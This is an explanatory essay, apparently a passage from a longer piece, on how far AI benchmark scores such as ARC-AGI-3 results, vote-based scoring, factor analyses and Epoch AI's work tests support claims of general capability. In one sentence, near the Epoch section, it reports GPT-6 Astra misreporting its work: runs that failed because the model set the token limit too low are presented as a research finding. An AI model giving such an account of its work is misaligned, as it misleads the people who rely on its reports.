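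By September people were drawing the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. According to Axios, he closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". Constantin wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score". That seems to overstate the score's role, since Axios' account of the briefing mentions circuit boards, a tax return and a result about prime numbers, but not ARC-AGI-3.

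How far the 99.9% supports a claim of AGI depends on how well a system without general ability could do at these games, which seems to be fairly well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a program that runs offline. Tufa Labs had also won an earlier round in June, with an entry that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes as a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code. Because Tufa Labs built its system for these games, a high score alone no longer rules out a specialized system. Astra's score is still better evidence of general ability than Tufa Labs's, because OpenAI built Astra for many uses.

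The results strongly support the narrower claim that Astra works out the rules of small, unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people do. With the provider adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. It adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people deal with.

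### Two ideas of fairness

The foundation began with one idea of fairness, that every system should take the test under identical conditions. It wanted its official scores to show how close models were to general intelligence, and a clever harness adds human intelligence to the result. A common interface also makes it easier to compare companies. Chollet argued at the launch that ordinary people can play these games without instructions or tools, so a true AGI should not need hand-crafted help either.

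The rival view is that every system should be tested under the best general conditions available to it. OpenAI relied on this view in its July reply, arguing that it had trained its models to keep their reasoning and that its products let them do so, so a test that discards the reasoning measures something no ChatGPT user would encounter. OpenAI also argued that tests rarely measure a model alone, because results also depend on less visible choices about settings and prompts.

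The foundation originally stated in its April paper that official scores would not use a harness. The weakness in this position is that some software has to send the model each picture and decide what else it may see, and deleting the model's reasoning is as much a design decision as keeping it. Using the same setup for every model can still put some at a disadvantage. The Decoder reported a disagreement over whether the foundation had tested GPT-5.6 Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's already offered.

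Human testers also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The foundation's policy aims to give people and machines the same procedure, with no extra information or help for either. By that standard, a model that keeps its reasoning is tested under conditions closer to a person's than a model that loses it.

Chollet accepted much of this. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He conceded that this creates "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now reports results from both harnesses with labels, since the standard one compares models through the same minimal interface and the adapter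 shows how well each does with its maker's own features.

This is a sensible compromise, though the provider adapter has drawbacks. The foundation cannot check the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from turn to turn, because it is hidden. A company could also develop a "general" feature with the benchmark in mind. And the boundary between a model and its harness keeps changing. The foundation gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique outside the model and was later built into OpenAI's o1.

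Which score to use depends on the claim. Someone who argues that a model can't do something should use its score under the best general conditions, because otherwise the harness may have caused the failure. A customer should use the score from conditions closest to the product they would buy. Someone who ranks two models needs scores from the same kind of conditions, and the foundation's results list still doesn't show whether conditions match. In November it showed 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 used a provider adapter, but the list does not give the harness for any of the three.

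### Tools and harnesses built for the games

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest of the public set. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model run Python code to search its own history and pick out what it needs. On a version of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the Duke harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

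The April paper lists three games as the researchers' targets, and TR87 is not among them. If that list is complete, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. That would contradict The Decoder's launch article, which described TR87 as a known game, and weaken the foundation's view that the results are clear evidence that such harnesses do not carry over from games their makers have seen to new ones. It is safer to conclude that a harness can remove the obstacle in some games but not in others, so an impressive result on one game is a poor guide to the rest. The TR87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid well enough to play, so an inability to read the grid does not explain the low scores in March.

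*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later harness that had models write the rules of each game as a program, check its predictions against what had happened and use it to plan their moves. The paper reports a score of 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on those games in the foundation's test. The harness is impressive engineering, and anyone who wants to automate a similar task could learn from it. But the result is hard to use as a measure of the models, because the designers knew what kind of game to expect and had access to the public games.

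Some tools are much more general. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness in which Claude Opus 5 could write scripts and search a log of the game with ordinary file commands. Programmers use such tools every day, so they arguably belong to the best general conditions. But they would not suit a comparison with the human testers, who had no notepad or computer for writing programs. The foundation made this point about its own trial of Astra with a code sandbox, in which the model built small libraries of game-solving software. It treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

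### One answer or sixty-four

Budgets also affect scores. The foundation's policy limits each run to $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs cost more, and one cost almost $50,000. The best run with the provider adapter cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Scores would be hard to compare if a limit constrained one model but not another, so testers should report what each run cost and whether it stopped early.

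The number of attempts is easier to overlook. A language model usually gives different answers if someone asks the same question repeatedly, and a tester can use this in three main ways:

- Take a single answer, which is what most users get.
- Take many answers and submit the most common one.
- Take many answers and count the question as solved if any of them is right.

Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, even if most answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over five wrong ones. A vote among 64 answers will then be right more than 99% of the time. If the model instead gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will nearly always be wrong. Voting therefore makes a model more consistent, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes more often than it gives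 the right answer.

Counting a question as solved if any attempt is correct is more generous still. A model that is right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10). This way of scoring is useful if something can pick out the right answer, such as a program that checks proofs. Otherwise the user has ten answers and no way to tell which is correct.

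In February 2025 xAI published a chart in which its new Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini on a mathematics competition. Grok's scores included a vote among 64 answers, while o3-mini's score was for single answers. On single answers, o3-mini was ahead. Either method would have been fair if xAI had used it for both companies' models. OpenAI's o3 preview also gained from extra attempts. On ARC-AGI-1, its cheaper run drew 6 answers per puzzle, while its more expensive run drew 1,024 and scored about 12 points higher.

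The 99% that Zeng and colleagues reported also includes some repeat runs. They ran every public game with Opus 4.8, ran those that scored below 80 again with Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each game. This rule raises the average even if the second model is no better than the first. Suppose each run of a game scores 90 half the time and 50 the other half, for an average of 70. Repeating only the low runs and keeping the higher score raises the average to 80. Zeng and colleagues disclosed the rule, so readers can allow for it. But in the official test the model gets one run and never sees its score, so it can't pick out low-scoring games and rerun them.

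### Pokémon with different maps

Public streams of models playing Pokémon have drawn larger audiences than any of these tests, and their conditions vary even more. Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at *Pokémon Red* in February 2025. A few weeks later, an independent developer, Joel Zhang, started streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the closely related *Pokémon Blue*. Gemini got further and finished the game in May, and some people took this as proof that it was the better model.

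Zhang's harness kept a labelled map of the places Gemini had explored, and Claude had no such map. Navigation is a large part of the game for a language model, which has trouble judging positions from a picture. Zhang warned viewers not to treat the streams as a benchmark, because the models had different tools and received different information. Comparing the models would have required running both in the same harness, or preferably each model in both harnesses.

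A more recent stream used a harness that gave the model less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed* with a vision-only harness, in which the model works from the picture on the screen. This is harder than playing with a ready-made map, so the win is better evidence of what the model itself can do. OpenAI mentioned the win to show how strange the 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 was.

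The contrast is weaker than it looks, because *FireRed* dates from 2004 and the web is full of guides to it. GPT-5.6 Sol's training data probably included guides explaining where to go and what to do. Nobody had written a guide to the semi-private games, and in the standard harness the model couldn't keep its own notes.

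## Estimating what one score says about other abilities

A score covers only the tasks in the test, however fair the conditions. Researchers can estimate how well it predicts scores on other tasks, because they have now tested hundreds of language models on the same sets of benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark nearly always do well on the rest, one score predicts the others well, at least for models of the same kind.

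### From one test to another

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on one test and 20, 60, 40 and 80 on another. The order is the same except that the middle two models swap places. To calculate the correlation, we convert each score to the number of standard deviations it is above or below its test's average (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average). We then multiply each model's two converted scores and average the products, which gives 0.8. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. A rank correlation uses the models' ranks instead of their scores.

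A correlation r between tests A and B leads directly to a prediction, with everything measured in standard deviations:

expected result on B = r × result on A

remaining spread = √(1 − r²)

If scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.8, a model one standard deviation above average on A should be about 0.8 standard deviations above average on B. Models with that same A score will still vary on B, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.64) = 0.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of these models will land between 0.2 and 1.4 standard deviations above average on B, and about one in eleven will be below average.

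| Correlation | Expected result on B | Remaining spread | Chance of being below average on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 28% |
| 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 2% |

The row for 0.73 is close to what researchers find in practice. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. One sentence on the page swaps these two figures, apparently by mistake.

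The expected result on B is always closer to the average than the result on A. Even if the correlation between the two is 0.8, a model that scores two standard deviations above average on A should score only about 1.6 above average on B. People mostly hear about a model because it topped some leaderboard, so the models they hear about will usually look more ordinary on other tests, even if nobody prepared them for the one they topped.

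"Average" here means the average of the models in the sample. A model can be far ahead of other models on two tests and still do worse than a child on one of them, so a high correlation can't show that a model has reached any particular level.

### One factor behind many tests

Twelve benchmarks have 66 correlations between them, which is too many to take in at once. Factor analysis replaces them with a simpler description. In its simplest form, each score depends on one hidden quantity, called the factor, and on something peculiar to the test:

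score on a test = loading × factor + remainder

A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, the model implies a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between them. Squaring a loading gives the share of variation in that test's scores explained by the factor, and the average of these squares is the factor's overall share. If every loading is 0.9, every pair of tests correlates at 0.81 and the factor's share is also 81%. A large share is therefore mostly another way of reporting high correlations and should not count as separate evidence.

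Researchers can always extract more factors, so they need a rule for when to stop. A common one is parallel analysis, in which they keep only the factors that are larger than those usually found in tables of random numbers the same size as the real data.

Psychologists have used these methods on people since Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) applied them to the 591 language models left after removing near-copies and withdrawn models from a list of 3,862. The correlations between the 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

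Newer samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the largest factor accounts for almost 70%, although up to three factors pass the comparison with random data. These results give real reason to expect that a model that scores well on one ordinary benchmark will score well on others.

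But the larger factor in language models doesn't show that they have more general intelligence than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that long tests give more reliable scores, which raises correlations, and that their 12 tests were fairly similar. Three tests of specialist knowledge correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, and none of the 12 tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence, and left open whether it reflects intelligence or accumulated learning.

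The factor also doesn't explain why the scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The two worlds would differ on tasks that no developer had thought to work on, which matter most for general capability. A model from the deep world should do well at them, while one from the contingent world might fail.

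Epoch found weak evidence for the contingent view. In its data, the largest component accounted for about half the variation, and a much smaller one was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on the smaller component did well at computer tasks that require many steps, but poorly at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness", and the lowest was GPT-5. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

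### Model size and release date

Among children aged 5 to 15, those with larger vocabularies tend to run faster, because both improve with age. Vocabulary therefore helps predict how fast a child runs when the child's age is unknown. The correlation might almost vanish within one school class, where ages are similar, and teaching a child more words would not make the child run faster. Size and release date may similarly explain correlations between language models' benchmark scores, since larger and newer models tend to be better at nearly everything.

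In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns examined how much of the correlation between test scores model size explains. He used open models, whose sizes are public, and 19 short tests that range from tracking shuffled objects to recognising sarcasm. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared, and size alone could explain about 47% of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns subtracted the score predicted by a model's size from its actual score on each test, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but what remains is about as strong as the correlation between people's scores on different tests.

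Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities" model, in which size influences a few hidden abilities, and these abilities and random error produce the scores. The model also converts the scores so that a gain near 0% or 100% counts for more than the same gain in the middle. It has two large factors, with 41% and 36%, instead of one with 72%. Kearns interprets this change as removing a factor that was a proxy for size.

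His own comparison suggests that converting the scores, rather than correcting for size, split up the dominant factor. A version with the converted scores but no information about size produced almost the same factors, with 41% and 37%. The largest factors in the new model also still track size, as expected, since the model lets size influence ability.

The evidence that the new model predicts better is also weak. Kearns hid each test in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it. The new model did better than an existing method on 12 of the 19 tests, and its average squared error was 1.16, against 1.47. The difference in error could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it comes from a single test about the order of events. The thesis gives good evidence that size accounts for much of the general factor, but not that this model solves the problem.

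A factor that tracks model size can still be a real ability. Larger models may do better on many tests because they are more capable. But a correlation across models of all sizes and dates overstates how well one score predicts another among similar models. Epoch makes this point about the METR time-horizon test, whose results run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order.

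A correlation can be much weaker within a group of models that have similar scores. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across all models, and a group's scores on the first test are only a third as spread out. Errors in predicting the second score from the first are as large as before, with a standard deviation 0.6 times that of second-test scores across all models. But the group's second-test scores vary less, so the correlation within the group drops to about 0.4. A buyer choosing between this month's leading models has the same problem, because those models' scores are close together.

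### When two tests of validity disagree

Some benchmarks use tasks closer to paid work, and their makers hope they measure something other benchmarks miss. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this on a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. The data covered 12 benchmarks, four of them "economic" tests of professional work or multi-step tool use, and 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The main analysis used the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and pass marks before starting, which makes the results easier to trust.

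Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on the largest factor. Adjusting for it lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. Zhu had required a drop of at least 15 points, so the result was reported as a failure. The exact figure means little because the uncertainty range ran from a 5-point rise to a 33-point drop.

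Zhu then tested discriminant validity by checking whether the economic benchmarks form a separate factor, and they did not. After the adjustment for date, only one factor passed the comparison with random data. Even before the adjustment, the second factor explained only 0.91 times as much variation as a single benchmark, while random data could reach 1.57.

Zhu got a different answer by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, once from their plain average and once from three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and the three factors 81%. The gain was larger than chance would easily explain, so the benchmarks contain some information that a single index loses.

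The disagreement is milder than it sounds, because a second factor has to be quite large to stand out from random data in a sample of 96, while a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better, so the result isn't specific to economic benchmarks. It did depend on the method. Linear methods worked better with three factors, while methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, worked better with the single average. Zhu always kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, so the study doesn't test how well academic benchmarks alone would predict economic ones.

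The size of the errors matters more for interpreting a score than the number of factors. The typical error was 0.47 standard deviations with the plain average and 0.43 with three factors. If scores on the hidden benchmark had a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error would be about 9 points with either method. So even the average of 11 other benchmarks can easily put two closely matched models in the wrong order, and one narrow benchmark will usually do worse.

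Any claim to have found a separate ability needs both kinds of check. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor across 83 models that still accounts for about 77% of the variation after the part linked to reasoning scores is removed. This is evidence that creativity tests measure more than reasoning. But better models also know more and follow instructions more closely, and controlling for reasoning doesn't remove those advantages, so the remaining variation could still partly reflect general capability.

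### ADeLe and the demands of each question

Factor analysis can only find abilities on which the models in the sample differ. The ADeLe Team, whose method appeared in *Nature* in 2026, explains that an ability shared by every model produces no differences in scores and therefore no factor. The same is true of an ability that every model lacks, so if no model could judge distances, factor analysis would not reveal it. The number of factors also changes with the sample. Earlier studies of language models found one, two or three, which the team attributes to changing models and to sets of benchmarks that were too narrow.

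ADeLe instead rates each question on 18 kinds of demand, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, with a separate scale for each. A calculation about a chemical reaction might need a lot of scientific knowledge, moderate quantitative reasoning and hardly any social understanding. A model's success rate normally falls as a demand rises, and the point where it falls gives the model's level for that ability. A statistical program can then compare a new question's demands with the model's record to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

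The team tested this on 15 models, from the old Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1. It measured accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right had received a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Predictions for GPT-4o scored 0.88 on new questions from familiar tasks and 0.85 on tasks the program had not seen. The lowest score for any model on unseen tasks was 0.73. Accuracy fell only slightly on unseen tasks, which is encouraging because people who argue from one benchmark to another are also making predictions about a new task.

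The ratings also show what a narrow benchmark leaves out. The team rated the questions in 14 benchmarks and found that none measured exactly the abilities its makers had claimed. A game that requires a lot of memory and planning can help fill in those parts of a model's profile, but it provides almost no information about social understanding or chemistry. Estimating those abilities from the game score again relies on correlations between models.

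ADeLe also has weaknesses. People chose the 18 demands and wrote the scales, and the team more or less concedes that a different list might predict just as well. The tested models are also old. The first version dates from March 2025, and the team acknowledges that much stronger models and agents have appeared since.

### When the correlation no longer applies

A correlation describes the models in the sample, so applying it to another system assumes that system got its score in much the same way. Special training for the test breaks this assumption. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 among ordinary models, and a developer trains an average model on close copies of the first test until it scores two standard deviations above average. The correlation predicts that the model will score 1.6 standard deviations above average on the second test. If the training taught nothing else, its score on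 that test will still be average.

The Tiny Recursive Model is a real example, since its best Sudoku version failed every maze. Gemini 3's exposure to ARC material is a milder one. A popular benchmark may lose its predictive value over time, because developers have more reason to practise on it once people use it to judge models in general.

A correlation between scores also may not apply to a different kind of system from those in the sample, even if nobody has cheated or practised. A correlation between chess and essay scores among language models does not make Deep Blue's chess evidence about its essay writing. The same caution applies to a language model inside an elaborate harness if the correlation comes from models tested without one.

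Small samples are a more ordinary problem. The next table gives the 95% interval for the true correlation when the observed correlation is 0.8.

| Models in the sample | Plausible range for the true correlation |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

Epoch's page includes pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common, and a figure based on five models is nearly worthless. The median over many pairs is steadier. The ranges in the table assume the models are independent, so they are too narrow for real samples, which often contain several versions of the same model.

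In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) sees signs that models are becoming more specialised, but the evidence comes from very few models. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the largest component had a share of 90%, or 77% after adjusting for release date. When Krakauer split the models by period and compared them on four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024.

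The 92% comes from eight models and the 64% from four. With four models and four tests, random scores would produce a largest component averaging between 50% and 67%, so the 64% is not evidence of any pattern. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. The idea is plausible, since developers now train for particular kinds of work, but testing it requires a larger sample of recent models.

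### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The best way to check any of these predictions is to give the models real work. Epoch AI has done this with tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Its staff grade the results by the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October 2026 round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

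Those two models also led Epoch's general index, which combines dozens of benchmarks into one number using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. So in October the best models for Epoch's work also had the highest index scores, and the small gap between those scores was consistent with their tie at the work.

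Equal scores on an index are poor evidence that two models will do equally well at a particular job, even when the index and job performance are strongly correlated. In a hypothetical example, suppose the index and a work test correlate at 0.8, and work scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across models. Among models with the same index score, work scores would still have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) × 20 = 12 points. The difference between two such models would have a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points.

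An index can also hide strengths and weaknesses that cancel out. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. For a company choosing a model to write software, the software engineering score is more useful than the overall index.

A model can rank high among other models and still fall short of a fixed standard. Neither of the October leaders met Epoch's standard for employees, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% means that the work satisfied 65% of the items on the grading list. Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier items. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned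 no answer, then reported the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying. Later models also fell short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the standard, including the two that top the index.

Epoch's test covers the work of only one research group, whose staff set the standard and did the grading. They also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, which makes sense for tracking progress but lowers later averages. Other tests of professional work cover quite different jobs. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but considered it bad at software engineering. A single test, even one made of real tasks, seems too narrow to establish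 whether a model is good at real work in general.

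## Reading a trend in general capability from narrow scores

People cite trends in successive models' scores on the same test as evidence that AI progress is speeding up or has stalled. Either conclusion can be wrong even if every score is correct, because percentage scores don't rise evenly with ability.

### How steady progress can look like a breakthrough and a plateau

Suppose the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a model's ability and the difficulty of the test, according to the logistic function:

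score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Now suppose a company releases five models, each two units more able than the last.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Score | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Gain in points | – | 10 | 38 | 38 | 10 |

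Few people would notice the second model. The third and fourth would look like a breakthrough, and the fifth like the start of a plateau, although every step was the same size. The last step looks larger when measured by the error rate, which fell from 12% to 2%.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that their scores no longer show which is better. ARC-AGI-1 became saturated when the leading models of three companies all scored 98.5%. Mistakes in the answer key can lower the highest achievable score further. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model will score about 95%, and scores will level off there whether or not AI keeps improving.

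We can straighten the curve by converting each score to ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which turns the five scores back into roughly −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. But the conversion makes chance matter much more near 0% and 100%. Going from 98% to 99% on a test of 100 questions takes only one more right answer, but it raises the converted score about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

The conversion also can't prove that progress was steady, because nobody observes ability directly and the equal steps in the example were an assumption. A flat line at 98% fits both a model series that is still improving and one that has stalled. Giving the same models a harder test would help tell the two apart, because only the improving series should keep gaining on it.

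### How the metric can create a jump

A test's scoring method can make the curve even steeper, which was the issue in a dispute about "emergent" abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. They concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. This worried some people because a dangerous ability might then appear without warning.

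In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that some of these jumps come from the metric. As with the Tower of Hanoi, small errors add up when one mistake fails the whole answer. For sums with ten-digit answers and independent mistakes, a marker who accepts only a perfect answer will give these scores:

| Digits right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
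|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 100% |

Accuracy per digit rises by ten points each time, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates this pattern. With 100 questions, the model that gets 60% of digits right would score zero more than half the time, and a reader might conclude that it can't add at all.

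Schaeffer and his colleagues checked this on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. When they scored arithmetic by how many tokens of the answer were wrong, the jump became a gradual improvement. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

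Although strict metrics can create false jumps, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some jumps remain under smoother metrics. Averaging can also hide real jumps. For example, training runs that differ only in their random starting point may split into a group that acquires an ability and a group that doesn't. The average over many runs then rises gradually with model size, even though each run either has the ability or lacks it.

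Another reply is that people often care about the strict metric. A telephone number with nine of its ten digits right is useless, so a model that recites telephone numbers does jump in usefulness. This doesn't contradict Schaeffer's argument, which concerns whether the jump reflects a sudden change in the model. But it makes the argument less reassuring for forecasters. They could have predicted the jump from accuracy per digit but not from whole answers alone, and it is often unclear in advance which partial measure matters.

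A sudden rise on a strict metric is weak evidence that a model has acquired a new kind of ability, and a long run of zeros is weak evidence that nothing was improving.

### Faults in trend claims

Some trends mislead for a simple reason: they join scores taken under different conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from different harnesses, so a line between them reflects both a better model and better memory. Tests with similar names can also differ. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) warns that SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, two tests of fixing software, are distinct evaluations, and that scores from different releases of the test Terminal-Bench are not directly comparable. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks itself, says that so many details of the set-up can affect a result that any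 two scores are hard to compare. The remedy is to rerun the old model under the new conditions or leave a visible break in the line.

Comparing a new model with an old baseline makes ordinary progress look unusually large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places many models on one scale, scores GPT-5 at 2.65, o3 at 2.51 and the original GPT-4 at 1.60. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is more than seven times its lead over o3, but GPT-4 was released 29 months before GPT-5, and o3 less than four months before. Both comparisons show a gain of a little under half a unit per year, so a writer can use either one if they give the dates.

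Replacing a saturated test with a harder one without accounting for the change is also misleading. In the logistic example, a model that scores 88% on the old test will score 12% on a test four units harder. An average over the tests in current use can therefore stay flat or even fall while models improve. Charting each new test separately gives the opposite impression, a series of steep climbs from near zero. Retiring a saturated test is sensible, since it no longer separates the best models, but a trend needs some models that have taken both tests. Without occasional runs of the old test, nobody will notice if a new model has become worse at the old tasks.

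The hardest fault to detect is reporting only favourable results. Suppose a new model is no better than the last one, and its measured change on each of 20 tests is pure chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the company publishes only the best five results, the published gains will average about 3.6 points.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) examined which tests companies choose to show in the announcements of 139 models that 11 builders released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one builder, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single model release. The most common test, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in 24.5%.

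Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench describes itself as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it called it one. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have called it a test of reasoning, and xAI changed its label from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Someone who collected published "reasoning" scores over a year would therefore combine results from different tests, and someone who collected "coding" scores would miss some relevant results.

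Tests with general-sounding names tended to cover less than their names suggest. About three quarters of announcements included at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning, but those tests focus heavily on science and mathematics. For example, mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam.

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements serve more as flexible ways to tell a story of progress than as standard measurements. Their figures clearly show that the announcements are a poor basis for a trend. The figures are weaker evidence that companies hide bad results, because the researchers could not see which tests a company had run but not reported. Some tests may appear only once because they are new or suit an unusual product. The researchers also excluded model cards, the longer technical documents that often accompany a release, so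 a company may have published a missing score there.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to solve the problem of changing tests by estimating one ability for each model and one difficulty for each benchmark. Its formula is the logistic function from the example above, with a slope added:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. The slope α_b is how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with ability. It is low if the benchmark mixes easy and hard questions, because models then improve on it gradually.

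Models that have taken several tests let us place those tests on a common scale. Suppose all slopes are 1 and model A scores 88% on an old test and 12% on a new one. Model A is then two units above the old test and two below the new one, so the new test is four units harder. If model B has taken only the new test and scored 50%, B must be two units better than A, and we can predict a score of about 98% on the old test. A third model that took only the old test can also be placed on the scale, although it shares no test with B.

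The real calculation used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the formula's predictions closest to the actual scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday language understanding, at 0 and its slope at 1. Epoch AI's general index uses the same approach with different units.

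The abilities of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units per year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. The formula contains no dates, so the roughly straight trend is not built into it. But the trend's straightness does depend on the formula's logistic shape, because another curve would space the models differently.

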